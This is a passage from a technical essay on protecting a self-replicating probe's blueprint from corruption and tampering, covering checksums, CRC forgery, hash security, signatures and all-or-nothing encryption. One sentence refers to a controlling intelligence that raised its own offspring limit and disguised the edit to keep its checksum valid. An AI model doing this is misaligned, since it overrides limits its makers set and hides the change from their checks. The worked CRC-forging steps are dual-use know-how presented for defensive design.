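| Error correction produces the wrong valid word | Almost always, if the CRC predates the error-correcting code | A check over the whole blueprint |

Enterprise Storage Forum's *Keeping Silent About Silent Data Corruption* mentions real storage systems that report writing data to one block but write it to the next. This leaves two faults on the disk, because the next block now has the wrong contents and the intended block still has its old contents.

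Disks can also lose writes. Dropbox, which had more than half a million disks in service, lists among their failures commands that should have saved data permanently but did not. The disk study found a disk model that sometimes reported a successful save while the data were still in temporary memory, where a power cut would erase them. In both cases the old block remains on the disk and still matches its old CRC.

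The storage systems in the disk study could catch many of these faults because they stored each block's identity (which file it belonged to and its position in that file) as well as its checksum. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found 365 disks with blocks that passed the checksum but had the wrong identity. That is less than a tenth of the number of disks with checksum failures, but no checksum stored with the block, however long, would have caught these errors.

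An identity or sequence number doesn't reveal a stale block that is an earlier version of the right one. If the makers transmit a correction to block 7 of the blueprint and a probe's memory fails to store it, the old block 7 still has the right number and a valid CRC. *Big storage* (Lindahl, 2008) makes the same point about small files that contain their own checksums, and recommends keeping the checksum in a completely different place. The ZFS file system does this by storing each block's checksum with the pointer that leads to the block. A stale block then fails the check, provided the new pointer and checksum reached the disk.

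Attempted repairs can also hide errors. Many storage systems keep a parity block, which is the XOR of the corresponding blocks on several disks and lets the system rebuild any one of them. Sometimes every block passes its checksum but the parity doesn't match. With only one parity block, the system can't determine whether the data or the parity is wrong. When this happened, the systems in the disk study recalculated the parity from the data. If the real fault was a stale data block, that repair removed the only evidence of it.

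An error-correcting code can also change a damaged word into the wrong valid word. The seven-bit code from the previous section can correct one flip because a flip at each position leaves a different remainder. Suppose the last two bits of 1101001 flip, giving 1101010. The remainder is the XOR of 001 and 010, which is 011, the same as for a single flip at position 4. The decoder therefore flips bit 4 and gets 1100010, which is the valid word for the blueprint 1100 instead of the original 1101. In this code, every double error leads to a wrong correction because all seven non-zero remainders correspond to single flips.

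The decoder detects no error in the result, so the final check has to be separate from the error-correcting code. If the makers calculated a check value from 1101 before encoding it, a probe can compare that value with the value calculated from 1100.

Some repair methods try many possible corrections, which makes it more likely that a wrong one will pass a short check. *Using Data Redundancy Techniques to Detect and Correct Errors in Logical Data* (2025) describes a program that uses parity to find suspect bits in a damaged archive, then tries different combinations of flips. With 20 suspect bits, there are about a million combinations. If a program tested these against only a well-mixed 32-bit check value, the chance of a wrong combination matching would be about one in 4,000. With a 256-bit digest, like the one the paper's program uses to verify the whole archive, the chance would be negligible.

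Finally, the processor that calculates the check value may be faulty. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) reports that Facebook, now Meta, had found hundreds of processors that gave wrong results without warning. Some of the errors were repeatable and came from defects in particular devices, not from radiation. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) gives a median of 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of testing for processors with known defects, or about one every seven weeks. In *SDCs in the Wild*, a study of graphics processors used to train AI models, Zheng, Wang and colleagues found that standard tests missed more than 60 per cent of the defective ones.

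Rubrik's *When a CPU Instruction Lies* (2026) traces failed integrity checks on encrypted data to a single processor instruction that sometimes gave the wrong answer on one cloud machine. The data-storage company spent more than a year looking for the cause. Programmers commonly use this instruction, which multiplies numbers without carries, to calculate CRCs quickly. A fault like this could make a probe reject a good blueprint. If the fault is repeatable, a second calculation on the same processor may give the same wrong answer, so the child should repeat the check on its own processor.

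### Using a cryptographic hash when nobody is attacking

An engineer who relies on a CRC's guarantees has to know roughly what errors to expect. The measurements suggest that this is difficult even for hardware that engineers can inspect, and a probe's makers would have to predict faults in machines built by its distant descendants. If one of those faults produces an error pattern that is a multiple of the generator, the CRC will never detect it.

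A good cryptographic hash has no known class of changes that it misses more often than others. A 256-bit digest misses a change with a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶, whether radiation flipped two bits or a copier swapped two halves of the file, so the engineer doesn't need a model of the errors. Nobody has proved this figure for a particular hash, but cryptographers have deliberately searched the leading hashes for exploitable patterns, whereas an accident would hit on one only by luck.

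Software designers do use these hashes to detect accidental corruption. Git, which most software developers use to track versions of their code, names every file version by its digest, traditionally using the 160-bit hash SHA-1. Each saved version of a project includes the digests of its contents and of the version before it, so the latest digest covers the entire history. Linus Torvalds, who created Git, said in a 2007 talk at Google that the hash was a consistency check, not a security feature. *Highly Scalable Masterless Distributed Filesystem* (Agarwal and Ganguli, 2025) describes a backup system that stores a SHA-1 digest for every 64 kilobytes of data, partly to check the data's integrity. Readers of the mathematical paper *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (2026) can use SHA-256 digests to detect changes "in transfer or storage" to its 98.9 gigabytes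 of supporting files.

Git and the backup system are only limited evidence that a probe needs a long check value, because both also use digests to recognise identical data. This requires every different piece of data in the collection to have its own check value. With 32-bit values, there is an even chance that two files in a collection of just 77,000 will share one. A probe that compares one blueprint with one reference digest doesn't have this problem, so it could use a shorter check value.

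File systems often use checksums that need less computation than SHA-256. Btrfs, a Linux file system, uses a 32-bit CRC by default, and ZFS uses a Fletcher-type checksum with four 64-bit sums. Both offer SHA-256 as an option, and ZFS switches to it by default when it uses checksums to find and merge identical blocks. MinIO's storage software uses HighwayHash, a fast 256-bit hash, to detect silent corruption.

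These choices support the view that a long non-cryptographic hash is enough to detect accidental corruption. If it mixes its input well, a 128-bit hash misses about one changed blueprint in 3 × 10³⁸, and it can run much faster than SHA-256. That speed is useful in a file system that verifies every block it reads. But fewer people have looked for patterns that such a hash handles badly, so engineers have less reason to trust that miss rate. A probe has time to run SHA-256 before it builds a child, so it doesn't have to rely on the less-tested hash.

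If the probe stores each check value beside its block, neither a CRC nor a SHA-256 digest will detect a stale block, because the old block still matches the old value stored with it. The probe also needs a digest of the whole blueprint, stored separately so that a failed update can't leave both the blueprint and the digest out of date.

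## Why deliberate changes defeat a checksum and what a cryptographic hash adds

Storing the check value apart from the blueprint guards against a failed update, but it doesn't stop an editor who can change the blueprint without changing its check value. The controlling intelligence that raised its own offspring limit kept the checksum the same by lowering an unused byte. Keeping a CRC the same takes only slightly more work.

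### Forging a CRC

A CRC is linear, which means that the check value of two strings combined with XOR is the XOR of their check values. If x is the blueprint and d is a string of the same length with a 1 at every bit that an editor flips, then

f(x ⊕ d) = f(x) ⊕ f(d).

The edited blueprint therefore passes whenever f(d) is zero, whatever x contains. Starting the calculation from a non-zero value doesn't help, because it adds the same constant to the check value of every blueprint of the same length, and the constant cancels out.

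Take the toy code with the generator 1011. From left to right, the four bits of the blueprint contribute 101, 111, 110 and 011 to the check value. For the blueprint 1101 the sum is 101 ⊕ 111 ⊕ 011 = 001, the same result as the long division gave. Suppose an editor wants the first bit to be 0 and doesn't care about the other three. Flipping the first bit alters the check value by 101, so the editor needs a combination of the other bits that alters it by 101 again. Let u, v and w be 1 if the editor flips the second, third and fourth bits respectively, and 0 if not. Each column of the check value gives one equation:

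- left: u ⊕ v = 1
- middle: u ⊕ v ⊕ w = 0
- right: u ⊕ w = 1

The left and middle equations give w = 1. The right one then gives u = 0, so v = 1. The editor flips the third and fourth bits as well as the first, and the blueprint becomes 0110. Its check value is 111 ⊕ 110 = 001, the same as before.

For an r-bit CRC there are r equations, and an ordinary computer solves 32 of them almost instantly. A solution always exists if the editor can freely choose r neighbouring bits. An r-bit CRC catches every burst of at most r bits, which makes it useful against accidents. Any two settings of the chosen bits differ by such a burst, so they must have different check values. There are as many settings as check values, so exactly one setting gives the value the editor wants. Four neighbouring spare bytes are therefore enough to forge a 32-bit CRC.

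A long blueprint would have plenty of spare bytes. Besides blank bytes, the editor could use the last digits of any measurement given more precisely than the probe's machine tools can follow. If the blueprint is divided into blocks, each with its own CRC, the editor needs 32 spare bits in each block it alters. A further CRC over the whole blueprint adds at most 32 more equations to solve.

Some checksums are not linear in this sense but are just as easy to forge, because every step can be reversed. *Colliding the sum checksum* (McPherrin, 2019) describes the Unix command `sum`, which keeps a 16-bit total and rotates it by one bit before adding each byte. McPherrin wrote a program that gives a file any chosen sum. It starts from the desired sum and undoes the calculation byte by byte, back to the place where the file has changed, to find the total needed at that point. It then chooses bytes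 that produce that total.

McPherrin once had to print the checksums of his homework files on the paper he handed in, to show that he would not change the program after the deadline. A dishonest student could not have changed the printed checksum, but could easily have found another program that matched it.

### The wireless standard that relied on a CRC

The designers of WEP (Wired Equivalent Privacy), an early security standard for Wi-Fi, made the same mistake. WEP was supposed to keep messages secret and prevent anyone from altering them on the way. To prevent alteration, the sender attached a 32-bit CRC to each message before encrypting both. The sender encrypted them by XOR with a keystream, a long series of random-looking bits generated from a secret key and a public 24-bit number. The receiver generated the same keystream, removed it with another XOR and checked the CRC.

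Borisov, Goldberg and Wagner showed in *Intercepting Mobile Communications* (2001) that an attacker can alter an encrypted message that carries a CRC without knowing the key or the message. Both the CRC and the encryption are linear, so the attacker can XOR a change d, followed by its check value f(d), into the encrypted packet.

The toy code shows how this works. The sender has the message 1101 with its check value 001, and the keystream is 0110101. The encrypted packet is 1101001 ⊕ 0110101 = 1011100. To flip the first bit of the message, an attacker takes d = 1000, for which f(d) = 101, and XORs 1000101 into the packet, which becomes 0011001. The receiver removes the keystream and gets 0101100, which is the message 0101 followed by its correct check value, 100.

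Borisov and colleagues explained how to use this to read encrypted traffic. If the attacker can guess a packet's destination address, a suitable d changes it to the address of the attacker's own machine. The wireless access point then decrypts the packet and forwards it there. (The attacker also has to adjust a separate checksum on the address, which is again a simple sum.)

Replacing the CRC with a stronger hash would have fixed only part of the problem. An attacker who knows the full contents of one packet can XOR them with the encrypted version to recover the keystream, then use it to encrypt a different message. The attacker can also calculate the right check value for that message because the calculation involves no secret. Borisov and colleagues therefore recommended a check value that depends on a secret key.

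### What each attacker has to find

A cryptographic hash should make three kinds of search infeasible. The table gives the number of tries each takes by brute force, for an r-bit digest and for SHA-256.

| Property | What an attacker should be unable to find | Tries for r bits | Tries for SHA-256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preimage resistance | Any input that has a given digest | 2ʳ | 2²⁵⁶ |
| Second-preimage resistance | A different input with the same digest as a given input | 2ʳ | 2²⁵⁶ |
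| Collision resistance | Any two different inputs with the same digest | 2^(r/2) | 2¹²⁸ |

Each attempt to match a given digest has one chance in 2ʳ of success, so an attacker needs about 2ʳ attempts. Collisions are easier to find because any two inputs with the same digest will do. A set of k inputs contains about k²/2 pairs, and each pair has one chance in 2ʳ of matching, so a match becomes likely once k is about 2^(r/2). The public numbers in WEP repeat early for the same reason. There are almost 17 million of them, but Borisov and colleagues calculated that a sender who picks them at random will repeat one after about 5,000 packets.

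To go undetected, somebody who alters a finished blueprint needs a second preimage, which is a different blueprint that matches the existing digest of the original. A saboteur who reaches a probe after launch faces this problem, and so does a probe that redesigns itself.

An insider who helps write the blueprint needs only a collision. The insider prepares a harmless blueprint and a harmful one, and varies the spare bits in each to make 2¹²⁸ versions of both. A harmless version and a harmful one will then probably share a SHA-256 digest. The insider submits the harmless version from this matching pair, the makers inspect it and record its digest, and the insider later replaces it with the harmful version.

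An attacker with a trillion computers, each calculating a billion digests a second, would need about 11 billion years to make 2¹²⁸ tries. With a trillion such computers around each of the galaxy's 100 billion or so stars, it would take 39 days, though the results would take tens of thousands of years to cross the galaxy. Self-replicating machines could conceivably build that much hardware, but not in time for an insider who needs the collision before launch. The makers would have to worry about such an attack only if they kept issuing new blueprints after launch. They could then use SHA-512, a version with a 512-bit digest, for which a collision takes 2²⁵⁶ tries.

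For very long blueprints, the figure of 2²⁵⁶ for second preimages is too high. John Kelsey and Bruce Schneier showed in 2005 that, for hashes with the structure of SHA-256, a longer message gives an attacker more possible targets to match. For a trillion-bit blueprint, their method would cut the work to roughly 2²²⁶ tries. Even the galaxy full of computers would need more than 10²⁸ years to make that many.

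### How SHA-256 mixes a blueprint

These figures assume that an attacker can do no better than try inputs at random. The designers of SHA-256 tried to ensure this by combining operations that don't share a simple algebraic structure.

The computer first pads the blueprint with a 1, some 0s and a record of its length, so that it fills a whole number of 512-bit blocks. It keeps a state of eight 32-bit words, which start at fixed values. For each block, it expands the block's sixteen 32-bit words into 64 words, W₁ to W₆₄, by making each new word from four earlier ones. It then performs 64 steps, using one of these words in each.

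At any time, the state consists of the last four values of a word A and the last four values of a word E. In Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Collision on SHA-512*, the step appears in the following form, which is the same for SHA-256 except for the word length and the constants:

Eᵢ = Aᵢ₋₄ + Eᵢ₋₄ + Σ₁(Eᵢ₋₁) + IF(Eᵢ₋₁, Eᵢ₋₂, Eᵢ₋₃) + Kᵢ + Wᵢ

Aᵢ = Eᵢ − Aᵢ₋₄ + Σ₀(Aᵢ₋₁) + MAJ(Aᵢ₋₁, Aᵢ₋₂, Aᵢ₋₃)

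The sums keep only their last 32 bits. Σ₀ and Σ₁ each rotate a word by three different amounts and XOR the results. IF takes each bit from its second word where its first word has a 1, and from its third word where the first has a 0. MAJ takes the majority of three bits. Kᵢ is a constant that differs from step to step.

After the 64 steps, the computer adds the state from before the block to the new state. The result is the starting state for the next block, so a change anywhere in the blueprint alters the calculation from that block onward. After the last block, the eight words of the state form the digest.

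In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, the cryptographer Jean-Philippe Aumasson (2026) explains that such a mixture is hard to untangle because XOR isn't linear with respect to addition, and addition isn't linear with respect to XOR. For example, flipping the last bit of the four-bit word 0000 gives 0001. Adding 0110 to each of these words gives 0110 and 0111, which differ in one bit. Adding 0111 instead gives 0111 and 1000, which differ in all four. In a CRC, the effect of a flip doesn't depend on the other bits, so the editor could write down three simple equations. In SHA-256, the effect depends on carries and on which bits IF and MAJ select, and after a few dozen steps the equations are hopelessly complicated.

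The addition at the end of each block stops an attacker from working backwards as McPherrin did, because undoing it requires already knowing the state from before the block. Each step on its own is reversible if the message word is known. Without the addition, an attacker could therefore calculate forwards from many versions of an edit and backwards from the correct digest, and could expect a match between the two sets of results after about 2¹²⁸ tries instead of 2²⁵⁶.

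### How MD5 and SHA-1 fell

Two older hashes with a similar construction have been broken. MD5, from the early 1990s, has a 128-bit digest, so a brute-force collision takes about 2⁶⁴ tries. Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues published a much faster method in 2005. They used differential cryptanalysis, in which an attacker looks for a difference between two messages that is unusually likely to cancel out during the hash's steps, then tries pairs of messages with that difference until one pair follows the planned pattern. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, say the break helped push cryptographers towards the different design of SHA-3.

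The first collisions consisted of meaningless data. An attacker can do more with a chosen-prefix collision, which starts from any two beginnings and adds calculated blocks to each until the hash function's internal states match. If the two files are identical after that point, they have the same digest. In 2008, Marc Stevens and colleagues used this method against the system of certificates that lets browsers recognise genuine websites. They prepared two certificates with the same MD5 digest and had a commercial authority sign the harmless one. The signature was also valid for the other, which let them issue certificates for any website. An insider could similarly prepare two probe blueprints with the same digest, have the harmless one signed, and substitute the other.

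SHA-1, which has a 160-bit digest, lasted longer. The US government adopted it in 1995. Stevens and another group of colleagues produced the first collision in 2017, with about 2⁶³ calculations instead of 2⁸⁰. A practical chosen-prefix collision followed in 2020.

*Solving for faster SHA-1 collision detection* (Reis, 2026) explains that Git still uses SHA-1 widely, but with software that checks each file for signs of a manufactured collision. On Reis's computer, the usual detection software ran at only 29 per cent of the speed of plain SHA-1, while his own version ran at between 68 and 81 per cent. The software recognises known methods of attack, so a probe's makers could not count on it against methods that cryptographers discover after launch.

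No known attack on MD5 or SHA-1 makes it practical to find a second preimage, which is a different file with the same digest as a given one. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved a preimage attack on full MD5, but the attack remains far too slow to run. If honest makers had launched a probe with an MD5 digest in 1995, an editor today still couldn't produce an altered blueprint that matched it. The known collision attacks on MD5 and SHA-1 matter most to makers who can't trust everyone who contributes to the blueprint.

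### The state of attacks on SHA-256 and SHA-3

Nobody has found a collision in the full SHA-256. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) attributes the trust in it to more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. Cryptographers attack versions with fewer than 64 steps to measure how much security margin is left.

Progress on collision attacks was slow for years and then sped up. *Practical Collision on SHA-256* (Li, 2024) presented a pair of colliding messages for 31 steps. *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached 35 steps. A preprint from June of that year, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps*, largely by the same group, estimates that a collision for 36 steps would take about 2⁵⁸ calculations, which is within reach of a large computing effort. It also describes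 an attack on 38 steps. Its 39-step attack works on SHA-512, which has 80 steps, but the method fails for 39 steps of SHA-256.

Preimages are much harder to find. Guo and colleagues describe a theoretical preimage attack on 47 steps of SHA-2, two more than the previous record, and call their results the first improvement in such attacks in a decade. Practical attacks reach far fewer steps, as the title of *Practical Preimages for 19- and 20-Step SHA-256 with Standard Padding* (2026) indicates.

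| Attack on SHA-256 | Steps, out of 64 | Has anybody been able to run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | 35 | Yes |
| Collision | 36 | Feasible, at about 2⁵⁸ calculations |
| Collision | 38 | No, about 2¹⁰⁴ calculations |
| Preimage | 20 | Yes |
| Preimage | 47 | No |

The collision attacks have advanced by seven steps in two years, and 26 steps are left. But going from 36 to 38 steps multiplies the work by about 80 trillion, and the attack on 38 steps would take the trillion computers about 800 years. At 39 steps, the same method is no faster than brute force. Further progress will probably need new ideas, and nobody knows whether or when they will come.

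SHA-3 works differently: it XORs each block of the message into part of a 1,600-bit state, then scrambles the entire state with 24 rounds of simple operations. Its designers published it under the name Keccak and invite attacks on weakened versions. Keccak Team's *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest* shortens the digest to 160 bits for collisions and 80 bits for preimages to make a solution possible.

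In October 2025, Bertoni, Daemen and colleagues announced the first solution to a five-round preimage challenge, which took a Chinese team about seven days and 2⁶¹ calculations. In November 2026, Liu and colleagues reported a collision for a six-round challenge that had been open since 2011. AI agents worked out the attack, wrote the programs and reduced the work required from about 2⁸⁰ calculations to about 2⁴⁹. The version used in the six-round challenge has a state half the size of SHA-3's.

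Aumasson had argued in July that language models would not break any established hash or cipher. He expects attacks on reduced versions to continue, but he thinks researchers have explored the possible kinds of attack so thoroughly that a new kind is unlikely. A six-round collision is consistent with his view, but it shows that a problem can stay open for fifteen years because few people have worked on it. A long record of failed attacks is therefore weaker evidence of real strength.

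### Why nobody can promise that a hash will hold

The security of SHA-256 and SHA-3 is a conjecture. Different blueprints with the same hash exist, and nobody has proved that they are hard to find. A general proof of this kind would also settle whether P equals NP, a famous open problem in computer science. People trust these hashes because skilled attackers have tried to break them and failed.

Designers can build a hash whose security can be proved from the difficulty of a well-known mathematical problem, but the mathematical structure that makes the proof possible can also help an attacker. Aumasson gives the example of VSH, which uses operations like those of the RSA cipher. Its designers proved that collisions are hard to find if a problem related to factoring is hard, but finding preimages turned out not to be hard.

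A probe program might have to rely on the conjecture for an unusually long time, possibly millions of years. MD5 lost its collision resistance after about 13 years and SHA-1 after about 22, and SHA-256 is about 25 years old. A collision found after launch is useless against a digest that honest makers have already recorded, so the program's long-term security depends mainly on second-preimage resistance. That property has held up much better, but only over a few decades.

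Quantum computers would make the search easier. Lov Grover's 1996 algorithm finds one item among 2ʳ possibilities in about 2^(r/2) steps, so finding a second preimage for SHA-256 would take about 2¹²⁸ steps instead of 2²⁵⁶. Because the steps must run one after another, extra machines help much less than in an ordinary search, and a trillion quantum computers would be only a million times faster than one. At a billion steps a second each, they would need about 10¹⁶ years. In theory, a quantum computer could also find a collision in about 2⁸⁵ steps, but the known method needs a fast memory with about 2⁸⁵ entries. A 512-bit digest would restore the full security margin in both cases with very little extra storage or computation.

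### Keeping the reference digest out of the editor's reach

A digest is no safer than a checksum if the editor can overwrite the stored value, because anybody can calculate the digest of an altered blueprint. The makers therefore have to store the reference digest where the editor can't change it, or bind it to a secret that the editor doesn't have.

The homework sums on paper are an example of a reference kept out of reach. A probe could keep its reference digest in memory that nobody can rewrite after manufacture, but a malicious parent would still choose what goes into its child's memory. The makers could also broadcast the digest from home, since it is only 32 bytes long, but the probe would need a way to verify that the broadcast is genuine.

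A digital signature lets a probe check that a digest came from the makers. The makers keep a private key at home, and each probe carries the matching public key. They use the private key to turn the blueprint's digest into a signature. A probe can verify the signature with the public key but can't produce a new one, so the signature can safely travel with the blueprint. The public key now needs the protection that the digest needed, because an editor who replaces it with their own can sign any blueprint and the probe will accept it. But one public key can also verify later blueprints. Each blueprint should carry a version number, or an editor could reinstall an old one whose signature is still valid.

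Leslie Lamport's 1979 signature scheme relies only on a hash function. For each of the 256 bits of the digest, the makers choose two secret random strings, one for 0 and one for 1. The public key lists the digests of all 512 strings. To sign a blueprint, the makers reveal the string from each pair that matches the corresponding bit of the blueprint's digest. A probe hashes the revealed strings and compares the results with the corresponding digests in the public key. An altered blueprint has a different digest, so a forger would need at least one unrevealed string. The forger knows only that string's digest and therefore has to find a preimage.

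A Lamport key can safely sign only one blueprint, because each signature reveals half of the secret strings. With 32-byte strings, the public key takes up 16 kilobytes and the signature eight. These limitations matter little for a probe that isn't meant to receive updates, and related schemes can sign many messages.

Most signatures in use today depend on specific mathematical problems, and they are less likely than hashes to remain secure. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break both RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. No such machine exists, but estimates of the resources it would need are falling. The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026) describes a public challenge to improve the circuit for a central part of the attack on elliptic curves. Participants cut a combined measure of the resources the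 circuit needs by 86 per cent in about two months.

Newer signature schemes that should resist quantum computers have had less testing. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard until July 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model found a better attack. According to Aumasson, the attack cut one version's strength from the intended 128 bits to at most 108. It was still impractical, but Samaa TV's *Anthropic AI helps uncover fatal flaw in quantum-resistant HAWK algorithm* reports that the developer withdrew the scheme. A probe's makers could not withdraw a scheme from machines that had already left for other stars, so they have good reason to prefer signatures that rely only on a hash.

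### Keyed codes that need no unproved assumption

The alternative to a signature is a message authentication code, a check value computed with a secret key that its creator and verifier share. HMAC, the most common type, feeds the key and the message through an ordinary hash such as SHA-256. Someone without the key can't calculate the correct value for an altered blueprint, as long as the hash is secure.

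Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter showed in 1981 that a keyed code can do without that last condition. In a simple modern version of their idea, the makers treat the blueprint as a list of k numbers, m₁ to mₖ, and choose a prime number p larger than any of them. The key consists of two secret random numbers, a and b, between 0 and p − 1. The check value is

t = m₁aᵏ + m₂aᵏ⁻¹ + … + mₖa + b,

of which the makers keep only the remainder after division by p.

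With p = 17, a blueprint of two numbers, 3 and 5, and the key a = 4 and b = 6, the sum is 3 × 16 + 5 × 4 + 6 = 74. The check value t is the remainder after dividing by 17, which is 6. Suppose an editor who knows the blueprint and t, but not the key, changes the 5 to a 9. The new check value must be the remainder of 6 + 4a. Each of the 17 possible values of a gives a different remainder, so the editor has one chance in 17 of guessing the right one. Knowing the old check value doesn't rule out any a, because each a has exactly one b that would have produced it.

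If the editor changes both numbers, the difference between the old and new check values is a quadratic expression in a. At most two values of a can make this equal to the editor's guess, so the chance of success is at most 2 in 17. In general, a polynomial of degree k takes any given value at no more than k points, so a forgery succeeds with a probability of at most k/p. Because the proof relies only on this fact about polynomials, unlimited computing power, a quantum computer or new mathematics could not raise the editor's chances above this limit.

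A trillion-bit blueprint consists of about 7.8 billion 128-bit numbers. With a prime just above 2¹²⁸, the chance that a single forgery passes is less than one in 10²⁸. The check value and the key together take up about 50 bytes.

The guarantee holds only if the key is random, secret and used for one blueprint. If the makers use the same a and b for an update, an attacker can subtract one check value from the other, which removes b and leaves an equation that at most k values of a can satisfy. Poly1305, a widely used code of this kind, avoids the problem by using a cipher to generate a fresh b for every message, but the guarantee then depends again on an unproved assumption, that the cipher is secure. Makers who expect to issue only a few blueprints can instead store a separate random b for each.

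Keeping a and b secret is harder, because a probe needs them to verify its blueprint, and anybody who has them can calculate a valid check value for any other blueprint. The code therefore protects against a saboteur who can alter the blueprint but can't read the key, for example because a sealed part of the probe holds it and performs the check. If all the probes carry the same key, an attacker who opens one of them can forge blueprints for the rest.

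## Encrypting a blueprint so that any error scrambles it

The checks described so far leave a damaged blueprint readable and rely on the probe to reject it. A designer could instead store the blueprint so that any damage makes it unreadable. The Foresight Institute, which promotes molecular nanotechnology, recommended this for self-replicating machines in June 2000, in version 3.7 of its safety guidelines. If a device carries a full description of its own manufacture, the institute wrote, its designers should encrypt the description "such that any replication error will randomize its blueprint". One flipped bit would turn all the instructions into noise, and a child probe could build nothing from them.

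The guidelines came out of a 1999 workshop in Monterey, California, and concern microscopic machines on Earth. Freitas and Merkle, who both helped draft them, reprint them in their survey. A second rule recommends encryption to discourage piracy and irresponsible proliferation, and the physicist Freeman Dyson singled out its value as a safeguard against hijacking. Stopping pirates and hijackers requires a secret key because they act deliberately, but scrambling works against accidents even if everybody knows how to reverse it.

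### Why scrambling would stop evolution

Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, argues that machines with such blueprints would hardly evolve. He starts from Price's equation, which in its simplest form is

change in the average of a characteristic = covariance of that characteristic with relative fitness.

Relative fitness is an individual's number of offspring divided by the population's average. The covariance measures how much the two quantities vary together, and it is zero if all individuals are the same.

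Suppose that one probe in a million has the corrupted offspring limit of 176 while the rest have 48, and that each builds as many offspring as its limit allows. The mutants have about 3.7 times as many offspring as the others, so by the equation they make up about 3.7 in a million of the next generation. At that rate they outnumber all the other probes after 11 generations. If the flipped bit had instead scrambled the first mutant's blueprint, the mutant would have had no offspring, and the covariance would have stayed at zero.

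Mistakes in construction mostly die out too, because a child inherits a copy of the stored blueprint, not a description of its parent's body. Yudkowsky's exception is a defect that reproduces itself without changing the blueprint, as a misfolded prion protein does. For example, a robot arm that fails to place one atom might build arms with the same fault. He expects such defects to have little effect on fitness, and imagines one that cuts the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999. If the population doubled every generation, the faster machines would need about 100 million generations to double in number relative to the others, but after 266 generations there would already be more machines than atoms in the visible universe.

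A commenter on the essay objected that a disaster doesn't require this kind of gradual evolution. For example, nanobots might replicate until a separate circuit shuts replication off. A single mutation could disable that circuit in a line of descendants, whose numbers would then grow exponentially even if nothing else about them changed. The probes with a limit of 176 are a milder case of this problem.

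The objection is correct, and it changes what the encryption has to achieve. Making heritable errors rare is enough to prevent complex adaptations, but to prevent a runaway, the makers need a good chance that no harmful error gets through in the whole history of the population. A prion-like defect that disabled the shut-off circuit would also be enough to cause a runaway, and no check on the blueprint would catch it.

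### Why ordinary encryption falls short

Most encryption relies on a block cipher, which uses a secret key K to turn a short block of data into another block of the same size. AES, the usual choice, works on 128 bits at a time. Changing one bit of the input unpredictably changes about half the bits of the output. But a trillion-bit blueprint has about 7.8 billion blocks, and the effect of an error depends on how the makers link them.

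In counter mode, the computer encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and XORs the results into the blueprint. If mᵢ is the i-th block of the blueprint and E(K, i) is the encryption of the number i under the key K, the stored block is cᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ E(K, i). As in WEP, flipping a bit of the encrypted text therefore flips the same bit of the decrypted blueprint and nothing else. A cosmic ray can change the offspring limit from 48 to 176 as easily as it could in an unencrypted blueprint.

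Cipher block chaining mixes each block with the one before it. In the notation of Rivest, in *All-or-Nothing Encryption and the Package Transform* (1997), c₁ is an arbitrary starting block and the rest follow from

cᵢ₊₁ = E(K, cᵢ ⊕ mᵢ).

The reader decrypts by running the cipher backwards, which gives mᵢ = cᵢ ⊕ D(K, cᵢ₊₁). Each stored block affects at most two decrypted ones. If a bit flips in c₈, then m₇ becomes noise, m₈ has one wrong bit, and the other 7.8 billion blocks are unharmed. If m₈ contains the offspring limit and m₇ contains only spare bytes, the result is a working mutant with a different limit. A flip in c₁ is worse because it changes one bit of m₁ without scrambling any other block.

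Disk encryption commonly uses another mode, XTS. NIST, the US standards body, approves it for storage devices and has kept it in a 2026 draft revision. A flipped bit in XTS-encrypted data normally scrambles only one 16-byte block, which makes it easier to recover files from a failing disk but doesn't satisfy the Foresight guideline.

### Spreading an error through the whole blueprint

Rivest's package transform does. The computer chooses a random key K′ and masks every block with it, as in counter mode:

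m′ᵢ = mᵢ ⊕ E(K′, i).

It then calculates hᵢ = E(K₀, m′ᵢ ⊕ i) for each masked block, using a fixed key K₀ that everybody knows, and adds a final block,

K′ ⊕ h₁ ⊕ h₂ ⊕ … ⊕ hₛ,

where s is the number of blocks. To read the blueprint, a probe recalculates all the h values from the stored blocks and XORs them with the final block to recover K′. If one bit of m′₇ has flipped, h₇ takes an unrelated value, the probe gets the wrong K′, and every block comes out as noise. Two blocks in each other's places have the same effect, because each h value depends on the block's position. Random damage to several blocks leaves K′ unchanged only if the changes in the h values cancel, which has a probability of about 2⁻¹²⁸.

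Rivest wanted to slow down people who guess keys. If a message is transformed before ordinary encryption, they have to decrypt all of it to test one guess. He warned of the scheme's "terrible error-propagation properties" and recommended reliable transmission, but a replicator would use the scheme because any error scrambles the whole blueprint. The two steps together take about three times as long as ordinary encryption alone. A probe that only needs protection from accidents can skip the encryption and so needs no secret key.

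A wide-block cipher is a more direct solution because it treats the whole message as a single block. NIST wants to standardize a type it calls an accordion. *Requirements for Cryptographic Accordions* (Chen, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as a cipher in which changing any bit of the input randomizes every bit of the output, in both encryption and decryption.

NIST has proposed to adapt HCTR2, a design by three Google engineers. To decrypt, the computer separates the first block from the rest of the stored text. It hashes the rest with a secret key, XORs the result into the first block and runs the block cipher backwards on it. The values before and after that step determine a keystream, which decrypts the rest. Finally, the computer hashes the decrypted rest and XORs that into the first block. A flipped bit anywhere in the stored text changes what goes into the block cipher,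 so the keystream changes from beginning to end. (The hash is a fast polynomial one, similar to Wegman and Carter's keyed code.)

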